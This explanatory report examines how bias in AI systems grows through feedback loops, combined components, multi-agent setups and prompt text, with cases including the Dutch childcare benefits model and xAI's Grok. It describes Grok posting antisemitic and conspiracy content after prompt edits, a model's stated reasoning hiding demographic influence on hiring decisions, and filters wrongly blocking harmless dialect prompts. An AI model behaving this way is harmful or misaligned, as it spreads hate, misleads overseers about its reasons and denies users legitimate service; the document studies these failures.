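If the next model learns from errors found per claimant, group B seems twice as risky, at 1% compared with 0.5%. A system that sends the riskiest claims for checking will then choose all 150 from group B. Staff find 15 more errors there and none in group A, bringing the totals to 25 and 5. Group B now seems five times as risky, although the two groups have behaved identically. If the model instead learns from errors found per claim checked, the rate is 10% for both groups. An investigator therefore needs to know how the training data handled unchecked claims.

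### Comparing runs with and without feedback

If a feedback loop caused the bias, the gap between groups should be small or absent in the first version, change when a new version goes into use, and stay level while the weights are fixed. Other causes, such as a change in the training method or a poisoned batch of new data, can produce the same pattern, so a rising gap does not prove there was a loop.

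A better test is to run the same process with and without the feedback. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using models that judged whether claims were true. They fine-tuned the models to be slightly more tolerant of false claims written in a particular style, such as an emotional one. A program chose the claims, and when a model accepted one, the program tended to show it similar claims next. Small differences between the models grew into large ones over a sequence of claims, but mostly disappeared when the program stopped using the models' answers to choose the next claim.

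The weights in that experiment never changed. The feedback affected only what the models saw, and the program was designed to make errors build up, because a model that accepted a false claim then received only false ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how fast bias grows through retraining. But developers can use the same design by training two new versions from the same starting point, one on data the model influenced and one on an equal amount of independent data. If only the version trained on influenced data has a larger gap, the feedback caused it.

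### The Dutch childcare benefits system

The false accusations of childcare benefit fraud that brought down the Dutch government in 2021 are a well-known example of an alleged loop. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits service used a risk model to score applications for childcare and rent benefits every month, and staff checked those with the highest scores. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of what happened to those applicants, the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases.

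The government has confirmed that the model learned from cases the model itself had selected. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), the responsible minister told parliament that staff first built the model from applications they had checked by hand. They later added applications the model had selected, along with the results of their checks, and the importance of each risk indicator changed as the model learned. Some of those results were wrong. The minister acknowledged that the service had wrongly cut people's benefits when they did not send documents or when the service failed to record them properly. The model could have learned to treat these cases as examples of incorrect applications.

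The model also used Dutch citizenship as an indicator, giving applicants who were not citizens a higher risk score. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), the ministry compared the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone who received the benefits. People who were single, had low incomes or were not Dutch citizens were over-represented among those checked.

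Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* describes the result as a "discriminatory loop", in which a self-learning mechanism reproduced the flaws in the design. The full report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), relies on the data protection authority's finding that the model was self-learning. That finding shows a loop was possible, but not that it made the discrimination worse. The citizenship indicator would have raised foreign applicants' scores even without retraining.

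Some evidence suggests that the loop did not steadily strengthen the link between foreign nationality and risk. A stronger link should have given the citizenship indicator more influence, but according to the ministry's 2021 letter, the indicator lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreign nationals. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The data protection authority found that it had disappeared from the childcare model's scoring tables by October 2018.

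However, the model had another indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which reflected how long they had been in the country. This indicator could have continued to raise the scores of recent immigrants after the citizenship indicator lost influence. The early years are also hard to examine, because the service did not document the model's training before March 2016. The 2024 study did not assess whether the model had selected people correctly, because nobody could reconstruct its selections.

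Staff also checked some applications chosen at random. If those records survive, investigators could compare the error rates of Dutch and foreign applicants in the random sample with the rates among the cases the model selected. They would also need to know how the difference in the two groups' scores changed from one version of the model to the next. Without that information, investigators can tell that a discriminatory model learned partly from its own selections, but not whether this increased the discrimination.

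### Breaking the loop

Developers should stop the feedback loop before they repair the data. They can suspend scheduled updates and stop adding the model's outputs, its users' ratings and the decisions it influenced to the training data. Keeping the weights fixed prevents the loop from increasing the model's bias, but people still receive biased outputs, so the operator may also have to restrict or withdraw the model.

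Cleaning the original data once will not stop an active loop. Suppose the 300 photos in the earlier example really show 150 nurses and 150 doctors, and the developers correct every label. If the old model is still tagging photos, it will tag the next 100 as "nurse", and the share of photos with that label will rise from 50% to 62.5%. A new model that picks the more likely label will then label all the women as nurses, just as the old one did.

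Once the loop has stopped, developers need to separate independent data from data that the model influenced. Every record should show whether a person or a model produced it and, if a person did, whether they had seen the model's output first. If a recruiter copies the model's recommendation, that decision counts in Taori and Hashimoto's formula toward k, the model's labels, not m. Software can help by marking a model's text. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers added hidden marks to their system's online translations because they worried about training on them later.

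The organisation should also keep a comparison group of randomly chosen cases that people decide without seeing the model's score or recommendation. It can use these cases to estimate how often each group really has the outcome, and as a source of new human labels for training. With 400 random cases from a group and an error rate near 10%, the estimate will usually be accurate to within about three percentage points. The records must keep the random cases separate, or they will be lost among the much larger number that the model selected.

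The next version should start from weights that predate the loop. Experiments by Roe and colleagues suggest this can prevent much of the growth in bias caused by repeated training on preferences. But restarting is not enough if the data are still contaminated. Taori and Hashimoto trained every new version from scratch, and the gender bias in their photo labels still grew because the labels reintroduced it. When the Dutch benefits service began developing a replacement for its risk model in 2020, it did not reuse the old examples. It chose new indicators based on staff experience and applied fixed rules to them instead of learned weights, although rules based on experience can also reflect people's prejudices.

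Developers who want to keep training a model on the results of its use can weaken the feedback loop. Combining ratings from all users helps when separate audiences are causing models to diverge. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on a small model, and the share of questions on which its two copies disagreed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. But combining ratings does not protect a small group within the combined audience. If 90% of the ratings come from group A, the model will mostly learn what group A likes, so developers may also need to give each group's ratings equal weight.

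Sampling labels in proportion, as in the nurse example, can keep a loop from exaggerating a skew in photo tags or training text. It is a poor way to decide who gets a job or a benefit, because two people with the same record could get different decisions by chance. It also preserves any skew in the original data. If the restarted version still shows a gap when trained only on independent data, the bias was there before the loop, and the developers have to correct the original labels or examples as well.

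## Parts that are fair alone and unfair together

A system can treat two groups differently even when each of its parts treats them alike. Suppose an employer screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B with a CV test and an interview test, and applicants must pass both. Each test passes 50 people from each group, so an auditor who checks the tests separately will find no gap. But in group A the same 50 people pass both tests, while in group B passing one test doesn't affect the chance of passing the other, so only about 25 people pass both.

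| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the CV test | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the interview test | 50 | 50 |
| Pass both | 50 | 25 |
| Pass at least one | 50 | 75 |

If applicants must pass both tests, group A gets through at twice the rate of group B. If passing either test is enough, the disadvantage reverses, and group B is 25 points ahead. In general,

P(passes both) = P(passes CV test) × P(passes interview) + c

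P(passes either) = P(passes CV test) + P(passes interview) − P(passes both)

The term c is the covariance, which measures how much the two results vary together. It is 0.25 in group A and 0 in group B, and the pass rates of the separate tests do not show it.

### What composition theory proves

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that this is a general problem. They mostly use a standard called individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the purpose of a task to have similar chances of a good outcome:

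|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are two people's chances, and D(u, v) measures, from 0 to 1, how much they differ in what matters to the task. Dwork and Ilvento extend their results to group standards such as conditional parity, under which equally qualified people have the same chance whatever their group.

Unfairness can arise when two tasks compete for the same person. Suppose an employer and a shop both want the only advertising slot on a web page, and the shop wins whenever both bid. The employer bids for half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men. The shop independently bids for 60% of the women and 20% of the men, because women buy more of its goods. The job advertisement then reaches 0.4 × 50% = 20% of the women and 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the men, although the employer bid for both at the same rate. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks, trivial cases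 aside, there are classifiers that are fair alone but become unfair when the tasks compete, whatever rule decides who wins.

Fair parts can also combine unfairly when people need only one success, as when students apply to several colleges. Suppose every college gives one student a 20% chance and another a 10% chance, and their qualifications justify a difference of 10 percentage points. With two colleges, the students' chances of at least one offer are 36% and 19%, a difference of 17 percentage points.

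Two groups can also have the same average chance at each college but different chances of getting any offer. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of an offer from each college, while half of group A has a 100% chance at each and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75% at each college, but if everyone applies to two, 93.75% of group B get at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of group A. As in the hiring example, group A's results at the two colleges are more correlated because its members differ more from one another.

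Some combinations of fair parts stay fair. If a set of colleges is fair overall and gives everyone at least an even chance of an offer, adding another fair college with the same minimum chance keeps the system fair. Biased parts can also offset each other. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that testing parts separately, without understanding the whole, is not enough to judge a system fair or unfair.

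*Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows that two stages that each come close to equal opportunity may not come close to it when combined. The problem is worse when a later stage compares the people whom an earlier one let through. A company might hire equally able people from both groups at the same rate, but put group B's recruits on teams with stronger colleagues. If it later promotes the best performer on each team, group B will get fewer promotions. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that the unfairness in pipelines like this can be arbitrarily large with only two stages.

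### Separating an interaction from a bias passed along

A gap between groups in the whole system's results may come from bias in just one part. To check, an engineer can measure the gap in four versions of the system: the original, one with only the first part replaced by a neutral substitute, one with only the second part replaced, and one with both replaced.

Interaction = gap(both) − gap(first only) − gap(second only) + gap(neither)

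Each gap has to keep its plus or minus sign. In the hiring example, a neutral substitute for a test is one that everyone passes, so the interaction is 25 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 25 points.

Suppose a system combines a search tool with a language model, and the gap is 2 points with neither original part, 7 with only the search tool, 5 with only the model and 10 with both. The interaction is 10 − 7 − 5 + 2 = 0. The gap is largest with both parts only because the search tool adds 5 points and the model adds 3. If the gap with both were 16 points, the interaction would be 6.

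Whether the parts interact depends on the scale used to measure bias. Suppose two independent tests each pass 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 80%, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Together they pass 25% and 16%, a ratio of 64%, which fails it. The gap between the groups is 9 percentage points with both tests, 10 with either test alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 9 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −11 points. On a scale of ratios there is no interaction, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that small biases can compound in this way when several systems make decisions about the same people, and adds that systems designed to cooperate could cancel out each other's unfairness.

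### Retrieval joined to a language model

Many language models use a retriever, which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Kim, Springer and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in RAG*, 2025) asked such systems to name famous people, such as athletes and writers, when either a man or a woman would be a correct answer. They scored bias from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women). Llama 8B scored −0.52 without retrieval, the retriever's top documents scored −0.25, and the two together scored −0.62. For the larger Llama 70B, adding the same retriever reduced the bias slightly, from −0.61 to −0.56.

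The team then fine-tuned the retriever to many different levels of bias and joined the results to six models. The bias of the whole followed a roughly straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system, E is the retriever's bias, L is the model's bias, s is the model's sensitivity to the retrieved document, and ε is any other effect of adding a document. For a given sensitivity, the two biases add, so the system's bias is mostly passed along from its two parts. The equation also shows why a neutral retriever would not have fixed the system. To give balanced answers, Llama 8B needed a retriever with a bias of 0.38 towards women.

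The retrieval stage seems to account for most of the fairness violations in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Changing a demographic detail in the input caused a violation at retrieval in 28.52% of cases, and in the final output in up to 33%.

In other cases, the retriever's bias is a poor predictor of the system's. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) used questions with two correct answers, one a man and one a woman, and counted how often the system named only one of them. The retriever was better at finding the woman's article on eight of nine topics, yet the system favoured the man on four. Balancing the retrieved documents by gender raised the average gap per topic, ignoring direction, from 1.69 to 1.93 percentage points, but on a second dataset it lowered the gap from 1.56 to 1.12. These figures show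 that the model changes the retriever's bias, but showing an interaction would also require measuring the model's gap on neutral documents.

The best candidate for a true interaction comes from Hu, Guan and colleagues' *No Free Lunch* (2024). They gave models documents with the biased examples removed, and the models' answers still became less fair. The documents made the models more confident, so the models replied "I do not know" less often and gave more stereotyped answers.

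Suppose a model declines to answer 90 of 100 ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped group in 8 of the other 10, a gap of 6 points. When given neutral documents, it answers 50 questions and picks the stereotyped group in 40 of them, a gap of 30 points. A model without the stereotype would show no gap with or without the documents, so the interaction between the stereotype and the documents is 30 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 24 points. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that retrieval often made small language models less fair.

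### A safety filter joined to an image generator

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) studied text-to-image systems that use filters to block harmful requests. A language model rewrote 4,616 prompts in five dialects of English, and the study tested the image generator and the filters separately. Dialect made little difference to the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing the toxicity score of its images by at most 1.89 points. But one text filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English.

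A filter that blocks a prompt before it reaches the generator passes its whole gap on to the user. The interaction is zero, and the filter is the faulty part. Random typos that altered the prompts to a similar degree hardly changed the rate of false alarms, so the filter's errors were not a reaction to unfamiliar text in general. Training a filter of the same type equally on all six varieties, instead of only on standard English, reduced the average false-alarm gap between standard English and the dialects from 11.47 points to zero.

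Harmful prompts in Jamaican English may be an exception. Two quite different safety methods both suppressed harmful images from these prompts more strongly than from standard English, by 9 and 12 percentage points on one measure. The researchers suspect the cause is the component that converts text into numbers, which both methods share with the image generator.

Filters with this kind of fault seem common. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined filters that clean training text and others that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Both kinds flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, and human reviewers would have kept about nine in ten of the flagged passages.

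### Several models deliberating

Developers increasingly have several language models, or agents, make a decision together, and the arithmetic of the hiring example applies to them too. Suppose three models each judge 70% of the people in each group correctly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent for group A but identical for group B, the majority is right 78.4% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B.

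In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had teams of three models discuss whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000. The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for each model alone and for the team under two discussion formats.

| Team | Each model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
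| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 or 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 or 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 or 9.9 |

Across all the teams, discussion usually reduced this gap slightly, but in the worst 1% of comparisons the gap more than doubled. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a team's bias from the biases of its members. The evidence is fairly weak. They tested only 488 people on this task, and if two-thirds were men, the margin of error on a single gap would be about 7.5 points. Comparisons on the same people are more precise, but a change of two or three points could still be due to chance. The study also did not test a simple majority vote without discussion, which would show whether the discussion itself mattered.

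Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents predicted which students would fail a mathematics course. The researchers covertly instructed some agents to favour female students and measured how far the gap moved from its level without the instruction. This measure already subtracts gap(neither), so the interaction is the shift with all agents biased minus the sum of the shifts with one agent biased at a time.

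In a system of two agents, one summarised patterns in the data and the other made predictions. With Gemini 3 in both roles, an instruction that biased the summary moved the gap by 22.8 points, one that biased the predictions moved it by 47.6, and both together moved it by 49.7. The interaction was −20.7 points, meaning the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because either instruction alone produced much of the shift.

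A larger system added an ordinary statistical model and a third agent as judge. If the prediction agent and the statistical model agreed, the system used the statistical model's answer. Otherwise the judge decided.

| Model in all three roles | Sum of separate shifts | Shift with all three biased | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 | +17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 | −4.5 |
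| Qwen3.6 Plus | 19.4 | 14.3 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 | −9.4 |

Wu and colleagues report that agents amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts, and that the pattern is similar across models. Their figures support amplification only for Gemini 3. The other interactions are small compared with their uncertainty, and three of the four are negative. On a second set of students, Gemini's interaction was only 2.7 points.

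Still, the design explains how Gemini's large interaction could arise. A biased prediction agent disagrees with the statistical model more often, but a fair judge can overrule it. A biased judge does little harm if few cases reach it. When both are biased, the agent's disagreements send more cases to the judge, which decides them unfairly.

### Is one part usually to blame?

Researchers often call a bias "emergent" when it appears in a group of agents but not in its members. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), for example, treats fairness as an emergent property of negotiation between agents. The word can mean that the whole has a gap its parts lack, which the interaction formula already measures. It can also mean that nobody could have foreseen the gap, but that claim depends on how thoroughly someone tested the parts.

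In an experiment on naming conventions, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024) paired up agents from a population of 24 and rewarded them for choosing the same letter. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds often had no preference between letters, yet populations settled on some letters far more than others.

The researchers traced this to the way individual agents responded to their memories. After one sequence of failed rounds, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Single agents were biased, but a test with an empty memory could not detect it. The experiment used letters rather than demographic groups, and critics have argued that such results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model repeats material from its training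 data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) contests this.

The experiments largely support the sceptical view that most supposed interactions are caused by one faulty part. The dialect penalty came from the text filter. In the tests of famous names, both the retriever and the model favoured men. Wu and colleagues deliberately biased their agents, and every model in the debates had a gap of its own. None of these experiments combined two parts that each had no demographic gap and found a clear gap in the whole system. Hu and colleagues come closest, but their result also depends on a stereotype in the model that its refusals had mostly hidden.

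The objection is weaker as advice on what to repair. In the hiring example, the interview might measure skill in group A but mostly accent in group B. That would be a fault in the interview, but comparing pass rates would not reveal it. Finding a biased part also doesn't show that making it neutral will help, since Llama 8B gave balanced answers only with a retriever biased towards women.

### Repairing the whole

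Developers should test the complete system and set limits on its final results, because limits on each part are not enough. To keep an overall ratio of 80%, three independent stages would each need a ratio of about 93%, and even that could fail if the stages' results are more strongly correlated in one group than in the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends analysing the whole system, including the people and procedures around the software.

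The test should also check results within topics and subgroups, not just the overall average. In the system that Park and colleagues studied, opposite gaps on different topics almost cancelled out. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer who bids more to reach women after finding that too few see its job advertisements. The total evens out, but the extra advertisements go to women without young children, because a shop still outbids the employer for new mothers.

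Retraining a part that passes its own fairness check may do nothing. Each test in the hiring example already passes half of each group, so training it to equalise pass rates would not change it. The employer could combine the two scores and apply one cut-off, or drop a test, and then measure the result. Reversing the order of the tests would not help, because the same people would still pass both. Order matters when a later stage compares those who passed an earlier one with each other, or when one part changes what the next receives.

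For competing advertisers, Dwork and Ilvento suggest choosing at random which one may use the slot before either decides whether to bid. If each has an even chance, the job advertisement in the earlier example reaches 25% of both women and men. But more slots stay empty, so the share of men who see any advertisement falls from 60% to 35%, and the share of women from 80% to 55%.

Moving a safety step can also make it less effective at stopping harmful images. One method that Kim, Choi and Kim tested adds protective signals to the text of a prompt. It spoiled about 50% of harmless images for prompts in Chicano English and 20% for prompts in standard English. Another method, which steers the image while the generator is making it, spoiled less than 1% for both. But for Chicano English it left 79% of harmful images harmful by one measure, compared with 4% for the text method.

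In systems of agents, developers can also change the connections between agents. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that denser and more competitive communication between agents generally increased bias, so letting fewer agents exchange messages may reduce it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, adding the statistical model and the judge cut the effect of a biased prediction agent by an average of 74%.

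Developers can also adjust one part based on the final output. Park and colleagues used the language model's answers to retrain the component that ranks retrieved documents, separately for each topic. This reduced the average gap by 51% on one dataset and 40% on the other without loss of accuracy. A single version for all topics did not reduce the gap on the first dataset.

An adjustment like this works only for the system it was made for. Kim, Springer and colleagues found that balanced answers to political questions required a retriever with a conservative bias of 0.40 for Llama 8B but only 0.04 for Llama 405B. Replacing the model would therefore undo the balance, even if the new model were no more biased than the old one. So developers need to retest the whole system after changing any part.

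## Instructions and other text added to the prompt

A language model can suddenly start treating a group worse, even if its weights stay the same, because the text in its prompt has changed. Users rarely see most of that text, since the prompt pipeline adds material from several other sources to the question they type.

### What the model reads

The full prompt for a CV screener might contain all of these parts:

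| Part of the prompt | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer or the employer | Accept only the top 10% of candidates |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose documents the search covers | The employer's careers page |
| Stored memories | Software, from earlier conversations | A note that this recruiter works in finance |
| Tool results | Other programs and websites | A web search on the candidate |
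| Earlier messages | The user and the model | Comments on the previous candidate |
| The request | The user | A CV, and a question about whether to interview |

Markers in the assembled text show where each part begins. The model then computes

P(next word | weights, all the text so far)

and repeats the step until the answer is complete, so any part of the text can affect the result. Developers train models to give system instructions priority, but this is a learned habit that can fail. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word.

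Text that biases the answers can get into the prompt in four ways:

- An authorised instruction has a harmful effect, whether or not its authors foresaw it.
- An unauthorised edit changes the instructions without the organisation's approval.
- A software fault inserts text that nobody meant to include, such as an instruction no longer in use.
- Hostile text arrives from outside, when the pipeline picks up something that a stranger wrote to influence the answer.

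### Ordinary instructions and memories

An authorised instruction can create a bias without mentioning any group. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) studied image generators that use a language model to interpret the user's request. The developers' default system prompts added gendered associations to neutral requests. A request that named only an occupation could gain male-coded wording before it reached the generator, which then often drew a man. Removing the default prompts significantly reduced the share of such words, so the prompts were a cause of the skew, although the model must have learned the associations in training.

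The position of text in the prompt also affects bias. *Position is Power* (2025) tested six commercial models by having them describe demographic groups to different audiences, with the audience named in either the system prompt or the user's message. Bias was consistently higher when the audience was named in the system prompt, and the difference tended to be bigger in larger models.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports a significant difference between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons when the user's message explicitly stated the user's group, but in only 1 of 24 when the system prompt included a name. Because a name is a much weaker signal than an explicit statement, this comparison does not show whether the cue's position made a difference. The paper suggests that a model may take an explicit statement as a request for a tailored answer, even when the user's group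 has nothing to do with the question.

Stored memories can lead a model to give two people different answers to the same question. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about people's emotions, with and without a profile of the user in memory. The profile significantly changed the results of 11 models, and nearly all of those became less accurate. Several of the stronger models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers, although the user's circumstances did not affect the right answer.

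An auditor who tests a model with an empty memory will miss a gap like this. The paper advises developers to check for it before they add memories to prompts. Developers should test the exact format they plan to use, because Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals of membership in the same group shifted a model's answers in only moderately similar ways.

### Context that brings out a learned bias

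A bias in a model's weights can be almost invisible under one prompt and obvious under another. Suppose a model multiplies the odds of an interview by 1.65 for candidates from group A. If a lenient prompt gives 98% of group B an interview, 98.8% of group A get one, a gap of less than one point. If a stricter prompt cuts group B's rate to 50%, group A's rate falls only to 62%, and the gap grows to 12 points even though the multiplier is still 1.65.

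The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks show how a prompt can bring out such a tendency, with realistic details producing gaps of up to 12 points. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. These warnings seemed to work in simple tests, where four open-source models had gaps of less than 2 points. The researchers then added the name, location and culture of a real company, Meta, taken partly from its public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, answering only yes or no, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

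The effect was hard to predict. Asking these three models to reason in writing before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but when they deleted it from the description, the gap stayed about the same.

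The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, and its decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its explanations for those decisions gave neutral-sounding reasons and never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then left the prompts alone and edited the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads. They compared activations for prompts about different groups and found a direction, u, that separated them. For each set of activations v, they calculated

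v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. Candidates at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, so later steps can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model.

The edit cut the gaps in the four open-source models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. The researchers had found the directions in a separate set of invented scenarios, mostly from names and pronouns or explicit mentions of a group. Yet the edit also reduced a bias in favour of candidates who listed a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, on an otherwise anonymous CV. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

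These results suggest that the bias came from the model's weights as well as the prompt. There was almost no gap without the company details, and when they were included, blocking the model's learned signals for race and gender nearly removed it. The prompt triggered a bias the model had learned in training, though the experiments do not show at which stage. Deleting the company description would have fixed that one prompt, but another could still trigger the bias. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests lacked detailed job descriptions, so the size of the gap in a current hiring system could be quite different.

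### Grok in May 2025

Two incidents involving Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show what can happen when an organisation loses control of a prompt. Users of Musk's social network X can get a reply from Grok by tagging its account in a post. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok brought up attacks on white farmers when users asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate and got a reply about these attacks that didn't mention baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

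xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat quoted, the change had bypassed the usual code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from editing them without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

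The company did not say who made the change or publish its wording. Some of Grok's replies stated that its prompt told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to bring it up even when irrelevant. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cautions that a chatbot is not a reliable source on its own instructions, since language models often make things up. The bot appeared to work normally by the next day. That quick a recovery fits a prompt change and rules out a repair by retraining, although xAI could also have switched back to an earlier model.

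In the same month, Grok posted that it was sceptical of the figure of 6 million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed the same edit. This part of its account is less convincing, because an instruction about South Africa would not obviously lead a model to cast doubt on the Holocaust. Either the edit was broader than xAI described, or something else contributed. The edit's exact wording would help settle this.

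An xAI employee had made a similar edit in February, telling Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users of X noticed both changes before the company did.

### Grok in July 2025

The July incident involved at least two changes to the prompt, one authorised and one apparently accidental. Times in the table are Pacific time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Weekend of 4 July | xAI adds new instructions to Grok's published prompt |
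| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A software update begins to add old instructions as well |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
| 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| 9 July | Musk launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI publishes its explanation |

The authorised instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* on 8 July that users were accusing the bot of tilting to the right again.

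That day Grok posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. It named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", described the methods of the Holocaust as effective and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's explanation, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". An update to code that ran before the bot had restored a set of old instructions, and they stayed in the prompt for 16 hours. xAI's staff removed parts of the prompt in a series of experiments to find out which lines mattered. They identified three. One told the bot not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

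xAI said these lines made the bot prioritize engaging the user over its core values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The company deleted the old instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies to check that the problem was gone. It said no other service based on a Grok model was at fault. On this account, a software fault had made the bot unusually susceptible to hostile text in threads. PC Gamer reported that Musk first called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it.

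### Was the prompt or the training at fault?

Before xAI published its explanation, several outside experts suspected that Grok's antisemitic comments came from its training. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the chatbot was probably running an early release of Grok 4. She said in Click2Houston's *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) that a fix would probably require retraining and that filters and prompt changes would only be "Band-Aids".

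Solomon Messing of New York University also thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a line in the system prompt. He argued in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a developer would normally prevent hateful replies through post-training or a separate filter. Experts who spoke to CNN pointed to how xAI trained and rewarded its models, but they had no direct knowledge of its methods.

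xAI had much better evidence than any of them, and also a reason to prefer an explanation that cleared its model. Its experiments with the prompt are the strongest part of its case, because removing one line at a time is close to a surgical change. The timing also fits, since a gradual drift in the training text would not make a bot antisemitic overnight. If other services with the same weights behaved normally, the weights were not enough on their own to cause the replies. But xAI's statement gives no counts or transcripts, and its other services had different prompts and may not have read threads from X.

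The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is too strong. The three lines mention neither Jews nor Hitler, so the content of the replies must have come from the threads or from what the model had learned. Echoing the threads does not seem to explain everything, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Hall told NPR that models learn toxic material from unfiltered web text and that the changes to Grok encouraged it to reproduce that material.

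Within a few days, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, deleted the old instructions and launched a new model. Outsiders who compared Grok before and after could not tell which of these changes had improved its outputs.

xAI could find out with a replay test, which runs a logged input again on the same weights with one element changed or removed. It would take the threads of 8 July and run them on that day's weights and on an earlier version, with and without the restored instructions.

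| When the antisemitic replies appear | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| With the old instructions, on both versions | The instructions triggered them, and recent training was not needed |
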